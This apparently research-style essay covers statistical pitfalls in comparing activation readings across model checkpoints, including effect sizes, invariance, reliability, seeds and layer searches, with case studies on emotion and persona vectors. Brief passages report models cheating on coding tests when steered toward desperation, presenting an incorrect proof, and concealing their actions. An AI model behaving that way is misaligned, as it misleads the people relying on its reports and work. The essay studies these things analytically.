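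The AUC, also written AUROC, follows from $d$ if both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. The difference between a random charged reading and a random neutral one has a mean equal to the gap and a variance of $2s^2$. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

which is 0.76 for $d = 1$. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, show that the formula also holds for unequal spreads if $d$ uses the square root of the average of the two variances. In their simulations, it was very accurate up to an AUC of 0.8 to 0.9. Above that range the AUC has little room to move. Raising $d$ from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.983 to 0.998.

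Studies of checkpoints usually run the same prompts through both checkpoints, so they can also use $d_z$, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. In the worked case, readings relative to the mean norm rose by 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.04 in each class, so the shift is 0.25 standard deviations. If each prompt's two readings correlate at 0.95 within a class, the changes have a standard deviation of only 0.013, and $d_z$ is 0.79. Pairing makes the shift easier to detect but doesn't change its size. Lakens recommends dividing the average change by the average of the two standard deviations when reporting results, and using $d_z$ to plan sample sizes.

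### Whose spread belongs in the denominator?

Suppose Cohen's $d$ between two classes is 1, and training halves the spread within each class without changing either mean. Cohen's $d$ then rises to 2, and the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.92. The classes are easier to tell apart, which matters when the direction is used as a classifier. But the response to emotion hasn't grown. Cohen's $d$ doubled because its denominator, the within-class spread, halved, so it would be a mistake to report the doubling as a stronger representation.

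Glass's $\Delta$ avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the control group alone. *Standardized mean differences in meta-analysis* explains that a treatment may change how much people vary, and that this change should not influence the estimate of the treatment's effect. The earlier checkpoint is the natural control here. One can also divide by the spread on a reference corpus of ordinary text. The table compares the three options, assuming that the spread on the reference corpus is 4 at checkpoint A.

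| Change from A to B | Pooled spread at each checkpoint | Checkpoint A's spread | Each checkpoint's spread on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading doubles | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Spread within classes halves | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
| Spread on ordinary text halves | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 |

Each denominator is misleading in one of these rows if the question is whether the response grew. Checkpoint A's spread misleads because of the doubled unit, which dividing the readings by each checkpoint's mean norm corrects. I would therefore use Glass's $\Delta$ on norm-corrected readings for the strength of a response and the AUC for separability. Glass's $\Delta$ also suits a series of post-training stages compared with one base model. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* suggests using the control group's spread in the similar case of several treatments and one control.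 Publishing the means and standard deviations takes little effort and lets readers calculate the effect size with the other denominators.

### What counts as a large effect?

Cohen suggested calling a $d$ of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably lowered suicide rates would matter even with a $d$ of 0.1.

The labels still appear in interpretability research. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features, which are patterns that a second network learns to pick out of a model's activations. The study inserted a few tokens associated with each feature into text without reasoning. The average $d$ exceeded 0.5 (which the paper calls medium) in all 14 configurations and 1.0 (very large) in six. However, each average used only the best result for each of the top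 100 candidate features, and this selection by itself raises $d$.

Concept directions have a more basic problem, because researchers construct them to separate the classes. Suppose the labels are random, so that there is nothing to find. The two class means will still differ by chance, and the difference-of-means direction points exactly along that difference. With $n$ prompts per class, the expected result on those same prompts is about

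$$d_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,PR}{n}}$$

where $PR$ is the participation ratio. Reblitz-Richardson's raw figure of 43 for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gives 0.93 with 100 prompts per class, a "large" effect obtained from noise. On new prompts, the same direction would average zero. A $d$ worth reporting therefore comes from prompts that played no part in building the direction or choosing the layer. A good yardstick is the $d$ that directions for unrelated properties reach on the same prompts.

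### The size of a measurement shift

An effect size can also show how badly a reading violates invariance. Fit indices such as the CFI help a researcher decide whether to reject invariance, but they don't express the size of the violation in the units of the measurement. Nye and Drasgow (2011), in *Effect Size Indices for Analyses of Measurement Equivalence*, proposed an index for this, now called $d_{\text{MACS}}$:

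$$d_{\text{MACS}} = \frac{1}{SD}\sqrt{\int \left[(\tau_A - \tau_B) + (\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,\eta\right]^2 f(\eta)\, d\eta}$$

The expression in brackets is the difference between the expected readings at A and B for a prompt with the same latent value $\eta$. The formula squares this difference, averages the square over the distribution of latent values $f(\eta)$, takes the square root and divides by the indicator's pooled standard deviation over all prompts.

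If the latent value in the worked case is 0 for neutral prompts and 1 for charged ones, the raw readings differ by 5 and 7. The root mean square of these differences is 6.1 and the pooled standard deviation is 3.5, so $d_{\text{MACS}}$ is 1.7. After division by the mean norm, both differences are 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.045, and $d_{\text{MACS}}$ falls to 0.22.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a small violation. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* applies Cohen's 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while *Psychometric Validity of the Areas of Work Life Scale* uses 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. It is more useful to compare the violation with the claimed effect. A reported rise in emotion of 0.01 equals 0.22 standard deviations, so a violation that many would call small could account for all of it.

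$d_{\text{MACS}}$ measures a violation only relative to the anchor the researcher chooses, because of the ambiguity described earlier. If she holds the intercept fixed and lets the latent value rise by 0.25, $d_{\text{MACS}}$ is zero for the same data.

### Unreliable readings and the smallest detectable change

Measurement error widens the spread within each class and so shrinks $d$. If $\rho$ is the reliability, the share of the within-class variance that reflects real differences between prompts in the concept, then

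$$d_{\text{observed}} = d_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

Suppose the true $d$ is 1.25 at two checkpoints, but the reliability is 0.64 at the first and 0.81 at the second. The observed values are 1.00 and 1.13. The effect would appear to have grown during training, when only the measurement had become less noisy. *What you see is not what you get* addresses the same problem in questionnaires by comparing sex differences in observed scores with those in a latent-variable model.

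Directions can be unreliable too. Alpman and Altun built each probe twice, using separate halves of the training data. Difference-of-means directions from the two halves had cosines of 0.78 to 0.97, but for probes that also corrected for most of the covariance between coordinates, the cosine was at most 0.18. To compare two models, they divided the cosine between the models' directions by the square root of the product of the two within-model cosines. The same correction could help with checkpoints. Suppose directions from checkpoints A and B have a cosine of 0.72, but directions from two equally large sets of prompts have a cosine of only 0.80 within each checkpoint. The corrected cosine is then 0.90, which reduces the apparent rotation from 44 degrees to 26.

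Medical researchers use reliability to decide whether a patient has really changed. They test people twice when nothing should have happened and calculate the standard error of measurement and the smallest detectable change:

$$SEM = SD\sqrt{1 - \rho}, \qquad SDC = 1.96\,\sqrt{2}\; SEM$$

*Measurement properties of the USER-Participation Restriction subscale*, a study of rehabilitation patients, divides the smallest detectable change for an individual by $\sqrt{N}$ to get the value for the average of a group of $N$. In the worked case, a standard deviation of 0.045 and an assumed reliability of 0.80 give a smallest detectable change of about 0.055 for one prompt and 0.004 for the average of 200. The observed shift of 0.01 is therefore detectable in the average, but a shift of that size in a single prompt would not be.

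Running a model again on the same prompt does not count as a retest, so the researcher has to resample the details she considers incidental, such as names and wording. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$ also understates the uncertainty if all 200 prompts share an error. Noël's experiment showed that adding test items barely helps when a single choice of wording affects every measurement.

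### Calibrated profiles of neurons in OpenCoder

Wilam's *Calibrated concept profiles* puts most of this into practice. He followed 169 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop, through 59 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, over two trillion tokens of pretraining. He measured the 147,456 individual neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks rather than directions in the residual stream.

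For each element, Wilam generated one set of prompts that used it and another in which the same word had a different role, for instance inside a comment or a string. He matched the rates of variable names, nesting and other surroundings to those in 253,398 public Python files. A neuron's entry in the profile is its average activation on the first set minus its average on the second, divided by its standard deviation on ordinary code. He measured that standard deviation separately for 20 kinds of position, because neurons behave differently on keywords and on names, and early and late in a prompt.

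To estimate the noise, he drew all the prompts twice, keeping eight basic code shapes per element and changing the names and surroundings. Each draw had 720 prompts per set. The median cosine between an element's two profiles was 0.986. He converted each cosine into a distance, $\sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$, and used it as that element's unit of noise. At the median cosine, the distance is about 0.17.

The overlap between two profiles has a floor, set by chance, and a ceiling, set by the overlap between two draws for the same element. Wilam treated the 5% of neurons with the largest entries as an element's carriers. Two random sets of that size would share 5% of their members, which is the floor. The ceiling for `for` was 87% at the last checkpoint. A `for` loop and a `for` inside a comprehension (a compact way of building a list) shared about 26%, which is five times the floor but less than a third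 of the ceiling.

The profile could detect changes over 1,000 training steps, the closest spacing of the checkpoints. Redrawing the prompts by itself produces a change of roughly one noise unit, so a change between checkpoints should clearly exceed that. The median element moved by 8.56 units between the first two checkpoints and by 3.56 units over the same number of steps around step 20,000. Python's `None`, however, moved by less than one unit in two pairs of checkpoints. Linear probes were not useful here because their median accuracy was already 0.998 at the first checkpoint and ended at 0.999.

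The noise unit is too small, however, because both draws used the same eight code shapes. Wilam therefore computed his intervals by resampling the shapes, but they were still too narrow by a factor of more than 1.5 for 33 of the 188 elements he tested. Changing the mix of prompts moved the profiles by a median of 2.3 units, about two thirds of the typical change around training step 20,000. The checkpoints can be compared only because they were all given identical prompts.

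His data also show the denominator problem from the last row of the table above. Neurons' spread on ordinary code shrank during training, so the size of the standardized profile rose for 144 of the 169 elements while the raw size fell for 148. The raw size of the `for` profile fell from 184.5 to 96.0, while its standardized size rose from 239.6 to 251.5. Wilam's rule is to read size in raw units. I doubt that this solves the problem, because a neuron's activation can halve without any effect on the model if the weights applied to it double.

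Removing the carrier neurons better shows how much the model relies on them. For 16 elements whose grammar fixes the next token, Wilam compared the loss after removing the carriers with that after removing random neurons. The median difference grew from 0.06 nats (the unit of the loss) at 4 billion training tokens to 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at 2 trillion. Reliance on the carriers grew while the raw response of most elements shrank.

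In a companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) reports that the set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint for all 169 elements. To check that he hadn't missed a point where the sets settled, he inserted artificial settling into the data. The analysis detected it in 99% of cases when the settling was abrupt and came between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, or was gradual and came before 500 billion. Studies that report no change between checkpoints could run a similar test by adding a known shift to some readings and counting how often the analysis detects it.

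### What is one observation?

A prompt of 100 tokens gives 100 readings, but they are not independent, and treating them as if they were is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises finding the level at which the experimental conditions are independently redrawn and using the number of units at that level as the sample size.

The count enters the standard error of $d$ directly. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which tests whether models can control their own activations, uses the standard formula with sentences as the unit:

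$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0} + \frac{d^2}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of sentences in both groups. With 100 prompts per class and a $d$ of 1, the standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 1.29. Class separation in the worked case could therefore have changed by a fair amount, even though $d$ is 1 at both checkpoints. If a researcher counted 100 tokens per prompt as separate observations, the interval would shrink to a tenth of its width without any new information.

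Prompts from the same template also resemble each other. If 500 prompts come from ten templates and readings within a template correlate at 0.2, they carry about as much information about the average as 46 independent prompts. A grouped bootstrap accounts for this. The researcher draws ten templates at random with replacement, keeps all their prompts at both checkpoints, recalculates the change in the effect size, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Using the same templates at both checkpoints preserves the advantage of pairing. Ten groups are few for a bootstrap, so the interval may be too narrow, as some of Wilam's were with eight code shapes.

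### Why one training run gives no error estimate for training

All of this describes uncertainty about the particular checkpoints. Claims about post-training usually go further and concern the method. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) distinguishes between a model as an artifact and the procedure that created it. If the same procedure were run again with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights or the order of the training examples, the change might be different. For $R$ pairs of training runs and $P$ prompts, the squared standard error of the average change is roughly

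$$SE^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{P}$$

where the two $\sigma$ describe how much the change varies between runs and between prompts. Suppose they are 0.01 and 0.013. With one run and 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.010, and with 20,000 prompts it is still 0.010. Five runs with 200 prompts each lower it to 0.0046. With one run, the researcher cannot even estimate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates these sources of variation for game-playing agents, training each of two architectures with the same 30 seeds.

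Estimating the variation between runs without repeating them is risky. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) first trained small language models in 16 configurations, once each, and indirectly estimated the noise at 0.0102 nats. Repeated runs later gave a standard error of 0.0013 for an effect averaged over two seeds. The indirect estimate was much too high, and another could be too low.

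The effect of post-training can even change direction from one seed to the next. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested self-training on a model's own majority answers, using the same 175 problems for each run. In one run, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. In two other runs, it learned 19 and 18 but lost 29 and 24. The effect can also be consistent across seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), preference optimization improved a model's descriptions of activations. The gain over supervised fine-tuning, calculated within each of five seeds, averaged 0.089 on one score, with a standard deviation of 0.010.

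Checkpoints from one run share its training history, so they aren't independent samples. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of the run and clusters its standard errors by run.

Cost limits how many seeds researchers can train. The guide for engineers suggests at least ten, and preferably 30, but *Pythia* (2023) trained one model of each size because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Researchers can use released collections of models instead. *The MultiBERTs* provides 25 pretraining runs of BERT, five of them with 28 intermediate checkpoints each. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides checkpoints from 50 pretraining runs of Pythia models. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (Parra, 2026) provides 25 models the size of GPT-2 small, five for each of five training corpora.

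A consistent difference can fail to reach significance when there are too few seeds, as in Parra's study of how well activations predict people's brain responses to sentences. On one dataset, models trained on English stories scored 0.053 higher than models trained on code, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.060. The English-story models scored 0.057 higher than untrained models, and every trained model beat every untrained one. This larger difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.145), because there were only three untrained models.

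The models in these collections differ in their pretraining, so a claim about post-training requires repeating the post-training, ideally from several base models. To claim that post-training left a representation unchanged, a researcher needs to show that the interval for the change lies within limits set in advance, as in equivalence testing. A non-significant difference is not enough. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) tests such a protocol on 1,000 runs of a small image classifier and on the 25 MultiBERTs.

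### Searching over layers

A study of a 28-layer model might calculate $d$ at every layer and report the largest. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a profile of $d$ across layers, together with the effects of steering, to choose layer 18 for its interventions. This is a reasonable way to choose a layer, but the $d$ at the chosen layer overstates the separation to expect on new data. If no layer had an effect and the layers were independent, testing each layer at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive in 76% of such searches.

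Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of 28 p-values by 28, the next smallest by 27, and so on, stopping at the first that is no longer significant. It is stricter than necessary here because neighbouring layers give similar readings. A permutation test accounts for this similarity by repeatedly shuffling the class labels and recording the largest $d$ over all layers each time, much as Gröger and colleagues do for similarity scores. The directions have to be rebuilt from the new labels after each shuffle.

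Parra avoided searching across layers by deciding in advance to average over all 12. His largest gap between stories and code at any one layer was 0.079, about 50% larger than the average of 0.053. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026), a study of image generators, instead specified three layers before its main analysis.

A single layer fixed in advance can miss an effect. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined models finetuned to have known quirks. Steering at the middle layer revealed a preference for Italian food much better than steering at later layers, but later layers worked better for a quirk about military submarines. When the right depth is unknown, a researcher can choose three or four layers spread across the network in advance and report the result for each.

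## Do published claims about post-training hold up under these tests?

Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training. Their comparison is unusually easy to check because the paper lists the average reading for each of 171 emotions in both models. To assess this claim and others like it, a reader needs to know which direction, unit, and baseline the researchers used, and how they checked that the direction kept its meaning.

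### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each emotion. An emotion's vector is the average activation on its stories minus the average over all the emotions, with components that are prominent in neutral text removed. They built the vectors from the post-trained model and applied the same ones to the base model. They measured the cosine between each vector and the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Some prompts were neutral questions and others were challenging, such as one asking how the model feels about Anthropic withdrawing it from service.

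| Emotion | Base model | Post-trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Empathetic | 0.035 | 0.050 | +0.015 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Happy | 0.011 | −0.006 | −0.018 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

Across the 171 emotions, the base and post-trained models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones, so post-training preserved much of the base model's pattern. The changes from post-training correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt, and an emotion that rose on challenging prompts usually rose on neutral ones too. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training shifted the readings in much the same way in every context, toward more negative, less excited emotions.

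A change in the residual norm alone could not have turned the brooding reading from negative to positive, so the unit is sound to that extent. The shift may not be negligible. Adding the brooding vector at a relative strength of 0.04 would raise its cosine by about 0.04. Steering with the "loving" vector at 0.1 led the model to encourage a user who believed their paintings predicted the future, whereas the unsteered model had politely disagreed. However, the 0.04 was measured at one token, and steering may act on many.

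"Gloomier" describes only part of the change. Readings for serene, thankful and peaceful also rose by about 0.02. The highest readings in the post-trained model were for empathetic, sympathetic and serene, and brooding ranked 19th.

The recipe for the vectors also limits what the readings can show. Each vector is a deviation from the average over all emotions, so the 171 vectors add up to zero before scaling to unit length. For any activation $h$,

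$$\sum_e h \cdot v_e = h \cdot \sum_e v_e = 0$$

If some projections rise, others have to fall. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. Questionnaires that ask people to rank their traits rather than rate them produce the same kind of score. The readings can show that brooding rose relative to playfulness, but not that the model became more or less emotional overall.

### A gloomier model or a moved baseline?

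Suppose post-training added the same vector $\delta$ to the activation at the colon on every prompt. If the residual norm changed little, the reading for emotion $e$ would change by

$$\Delta_e \approx \frac{\delta \cdot \hat{v}_e}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The changes on neutral and challenging prompts would then be almost the same, and noise could easily lower their correlation from 1 to 0.90. But the correlation would be just as high if the model had come to predict a gloomier Assistant in every conversation. A test of scalar invariance could rule out some offsets, but not one that lies along the emotion directions.

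Emotion vectors differ mainly in valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal, so similar emotions have similar vectors. The list's orderly pattern is therefore not conclusive, because almost any offset with a component along these two axes would raise a group of related emotions and lower their opposites. To test how unusual the pattern is, a researcher could draw random offsets with the same covariance as the model's activations and compute the 171 changes each would produce.

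The changes were somewhat larger on the challenging prompts, which does count against a pure offset. For instance, if brooding rose by 0.036 on neutral prompts and 0.044 on challenging ones, a shared offset could not explain the extra 0.008 unless the two sets of prompts also differed in residual norm. This difference is better evidence of a changed emotional response than the 0.90 correlation, although the paper emphasizes the correlation more.

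Another part of the same paper suggests that the baseline did move, at least for one emotion. The researchers asked both models how they would feel about each of 64 activities and read the vectors on the words that named the activity. The published readings for "blissful" are lower in the post-trained model for all 64, by 0.006 on average. The distance between the highest and lowest activity hardly changed (0.056 in the base model and 0.057 in the post-trained one). In the factor model's terms, the loading stayed the same while either the intercept or the latent value fell for every activity. A lower intercept seems more likely, because it is hard to see why activities as different as converting units and helping to build bioweapons would both become less blissful.

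The comparison assumes that the vectors kept their meaning, and Sofroniew and colleagues' main support for this is a steering experiment. They first measured how well each emotion vector's reading on an activity predicted the model's preference for that activity, using Elo ratings computed from pairwise choices. They then steered with 35 of the vectors and recorded how far the ratings moved. Emotions that predicted preference better also changed it more when steered. Using the same vectors, the correlation was 0.85 in the post-trained model and 0.87 in the base model.

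This is good evidence that the vectors represent something similar in both models. It is weak evidence that the unit is the same, because the correlation would be just as high if every steering effect were twice as large in one model. The ratings are also not directly comparable, because the base model's preferences were weaker and the researchers therefore scored each of its choices as a simple win or loss. Steering cannot locate the zero point either, because it adds a known amount to the existing activation.

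The preference data also give a reason to be cautious about using these readings to explain behaviour. Being free from human oversight fell from an above-average rating of 1,619 in the base model to 620, one of the lowest, in the post-trained model, with no matching change in either emotion reading. Its "hostile" reading hardly moved, from 0.012 to 0.011, and its "blissful" reading fell by the usual 0.006.

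The researchers also compare the two models' replies. When asked about being withdrawn from service, the base model said it would accept the decision, while the post-trained model said it found "something unsettling about obsolescence". These replies fit the readings, but they come from prompts where the readings had changed a lot. If the Assistant had become gloomier in general, its replies to neutral questions should be gloomier too. Raters who don't know which model wrote which reply could check this.

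| Experiment | Expected if the Assistant became gloomier | Expected if only the baseline moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the tone of replies to neutral questions | Post-trained replies are gloomier | No difference |
| Subtract the average shift at the colon before the model replies | Replies become more cheerful | No more effect than a random vector of equal length |
| Read the same vectors at a colon after another character's name | Little or no shift | A similar shift |

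The second experiment seems the most informative, because it tests whether the rest of the model uses the shift. The third would miss a change that made every character gloomier, so we need the other two to interpret its result.

### Which assistant does the base model expect?

A post-trained model has processed user messages followed by the Assistant's turn throughout its training, and it treats the colon as the cue to begin its own reply. A base model treats the same text as a document that could continue in many ways. The two readings may therefore differ because the models predict different replies, even if they represent emotions identically.

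The base model in this study evidently recognized the format, since in one reply it described itself as an AI assistant "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". But its version of this character came from its pretraining text, whereas post-training shaped the other model's Assistant directly. The study therefore compares two characters. This is compatible with the conclusion as Sofroniew and colleagues word it, which is about how the model represents the Assistant, but it would not support a claim that post-training altered the model's representation of sadness.

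A base model may also be less certain about which character will answer. If half of its likely replies are cheerful and half are flat, the activation at the colon could be a mixture that gives weak readings for both. If post-training only made the model more certain, the change in the readings would then look like a stronger emotion.

The activities offer a partial check, because both models read the same words there and neither was about to reply. On those words the "hostile" reading fell by 0.001 on average, compared with 0.008 at the colon, and the "blissful" reading fell by 0.006, compared with 0.009 at the colon. The prompts and layers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the drop in hostility has more to do with the expected reply and the drop in bliss is more general. The researchers also found that the shifts grew toward the later layers. They take this as a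 sign that the colon reflects the planned reply, although an offset that accumulates from layer to layer would grow as well.

Researchers could control for the format in two fairly simple ways. They could place several exchanges written by the post-trained model before each prompt, so that the base model predicts replies from the same character. If the base model's readings then moved most of the way to the post-trained values, the original difference would mainly reflect which character the model was predicting. They could also give both models the same reply and read the vectors on its words, which removes any difference in what the models were about to write.

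### Comparisons between released Claude models

Anthropic's system cards compare emotion readings between models that may not share coordinates. The card for Claude Mythos Preview includes Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which belong to different size classes, so Anthropic almost certainly rebuilt the emotion vectors for each model. If each model also wrote its own stories, as Sonnet 4.5 did, the vectors were built from different text. Averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion would keep random error small, but it would not remove a consistent difference in how two models write about sadness.

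A cosine of 0.02 with the sadness vector may therefore mean different things in two Claude models. Comparisons within one model avoid this problem, because the unit doesn't affect which set of prompts scores higher. For example, Anthropic compared questions about a model's own circumstances (450 of them, according to *Emotion Probes*, an outside summary of the card) with prompts from distressed users. The result still depends on the prompts and on what the vectors represent.

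The same is true of the correlations between emotion readings and task preferences that Anthropic reports. In Mythos Preview, preference for a task correlated at 0.50 with the reading for awestruck and at −0.61 with the reading for indifferent. When Anthropic instead asked which task would be most helpful, the correlations changed, and the highest was with desperate, at 0.48. The obvious explanation is that the most helpful tasks involve desperate users, which means the vectors respond to the situation in the prompt as well as to anything about the model.

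The card also follows emotions through single transcripts. In one, a tool returned nothing over 847 attempts. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. Anthropic standardized these curves and smoothed them over 2,000 tokens. They still show when each reading rose or fell, which is enough for this analysis. Comparing their heights between models would be valid only if the means and standard deviations came from a common reference.

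Small changes in the prompt can affect probe readings as much as the choice of model. In *Fable and Mythos*, Mowshowitz reports that emotion probes on a later model, Mythos 5, gave higher readings for joy and tranquillity and lower ones for sadness and fear when a question began by saying that it came from Anthropic's model welfare team. Two models' readings could therefore differ merely because the models respond differently to such an introduction. The newest card covers Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in its welfare assessment.

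### Do the vectors track emotions or situations?

A more basic criticism is that the vectors may not measure emotions in any of these models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that a model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. People describe situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would pick up some of these features. Steering with the vectors would still work, but only because they are a proxy for the situational features.

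Peiris's best evidence comes from a transcript in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The "desperate" reading rose during the failed attempts and fell when the model settled for a trivial version of the problem. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this easier to explain if the vectors track whether the model has a way forward. She adds that steering Sonnet 4.5 toward desperation made it cheat more on coding tests without sounding desperate, and that steering it away from calm made it both cheat more and sound agitated.

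The wrong proof is weaker evidence than she suggests, because people also feel satisfied with wrong proofs, and some theories hold that human emotions consist largely of judgements about one's situation. The situational account is flexible too, since one can describe almost any sequence of readings as a change of context. But Peiris proposes a test that could distinguish the two accounts. For two episodes in which the model concealed what it was doing, Anthropic reported that learned features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but did not report emotion readings. If the emotion vectors stayed flat in those episodes, the 171 emotions would be missing something that matters for the model's behaviour.

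Her argument adds possible explanations for changes in readings across post-training. A higher reading for "brooding" might mean that the trained model treats conversations as more serious or as calling for more caution, and invariance tests would not reveal this.

### A valence direction before and after reinforcement learning

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a difference-of-means direction for good versus bad outcomes and tests whether it represents how good the outcome is. The main model, Qwen3-4B, moved through a maze described in text. At a fixed point, an unavoidable wind carried it to a tile worth either 15 or −15 points. In some episodes, the model was told the destination three steps ahead.

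If it did, the direction should give the same reading for the same known outcome, however the model learned of that outcome. Li and colleagues tested this by building the direction in one condition and using it in another. They then trained the model on mazes with reinforcement learning and repeated the whole analysis with a direction rebuilt at the new checkpoint.

| Test | Before training | After training |
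|---|---|---|
| AUC above 0.5 kept when words replaced numbers in the score report | 87% | 97% |
| AUC above 0.5 kept from announced to unannounced episodes | 24% | 40% |
| Direction's share of the explained variance in future reward | 3% | 38% |
| Reduction in the announcement's effect on actions when the direction is removed | 2% | 19% |

The direction depended heavily on the history and little on the wording of the outcome. In a further test on the untrained model, replacing the earlier announcement in a finished transcript with its opposite reversed the average difference between good and bad outcomes, even though the wind had already carried the model to its tile. Replacing the report of where the model had landed had little effect. Training strengthened the direction's relation to future reward but left much of this dependence on history in place.

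None of these measures is in the residual stream's raw units, and both checkpoints were tested on the same mazes, which avoids most of the problems in the emotion comparison. The result in the last row still depends heavily on the denominator. Its percentages are relative to the difference in the model's actions after good and bad announcements, which training halved from 0.239 to 0.113. In absolute terms, removing the direction reduced this difference by 0.004 before training and by 0.022 after. Relative to removing random directions, the reduction was 0.010 before and 0.022 after. The model's reliance on the direction therefore grew elevenfold as a percentage, fivefold in absolute terms, or twofold relative to random directions.

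Rebuilding the direction also leaves it unclear whether training tied the old direction more closely to future reward or created a new representation that the contrast between good and bad outcomes now picks up. Applying the old direction to the trained model would help distinguish these possibilities. The comparison comes from only one training run.

### Persona vectors and many fine-tuned models

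Researchers can check activation readings against behaviour by comparing many trained models. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. To find each vector, they instructed a chat model to show the trait or to avoid it, then took the difference between its average activations over the two sets of replies. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a range of datasets, many of them deliberately flawed. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the change in activation at the last prompt token and projected it onto the original model's persona vectors.

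Across the fine-tuned models, this shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the trait appeared in the models' answers. Every version started from the same weights, so the shifts were measured from a shared baseline. Both models had already been through post-training, so the chat format was familiar before and after fine-tuning. An offset unrelated to behaviour would have weakened the correlations. These results provide much stronger support than a single pair of checkpoints could.

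It is less clear that the shifts are specific to a trait. Chen and colleagues still found correlations of 0.34 to 0.86 when they compared a trait with shifts along the vectors for other traits. Flawed training data may move a model in a direction that all the vectors partly share. The datasets also produced a wide range of behaviour, which tends to raise correlations. Ordinary post-training may produce much smaller shifts, for which the same vectors could be poor predictors.

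The design would suit the emotion question. If Anthropic post-trained one base model in ten different ways, it could test whether the versions that shift most toward "gloomy" also write the gloomiest replies.

### Changed geometry, occupancy or gain

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* separates three changes that a single reading mixes together. It models the probability of a behaviour, such as sycophancy, as

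$$p = \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \cdot (z + \tau)\right), \qquad z = U^\top \phi$$

where $\phi$ is a standardized vector of neuron activations, $U$ a small set of directions that spans the subspace linked to the behaviour, and $z$ the position within that subspace. The vector $\beta$ expresses how strongly a position affects the behaviour, and $\tau$ sets the threshold. Training can change the geometry (the subspace itself), the occupancy (where the model's states lie in it) or the gain (the effect of a given position on the behaviour).

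In the emotion study, Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the geometry was unchanged and reported a change in occupancy. Their steering experiments are relevant to gain, but comparing gain would require the size of the effect per unit of steering in each model, not two similar correlations.

To see which change post-training causes, the study trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, sycophancy and repetitive text. It compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. The study measured the overlap between the subspaces before and after training as the average squared cosine of the angles between them, so 1 means they are identical. The overlap averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. The paper concludes that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while reward-based training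 mainly changes how the model uses the geometry it already has.

The paper's two behaviour scores make this less convincing. In the table, "up" means training toward more of the behaviour, and "down" means training toward less of it.

| Behaviour and method | Mean overlap with base | First score, up and down | Second score, up and down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.70 | 0.97 and 0.92 | 0.72 and 0.37 |
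| Repetition, DPO | 0.94 | 0.92 and 0.89 | 0.40 and 0.43 |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.79 | 0.89 and 0.44 | 0.65 and 0.33 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94 | 0.37 and 0.34 | 0.47 and 0.44 |

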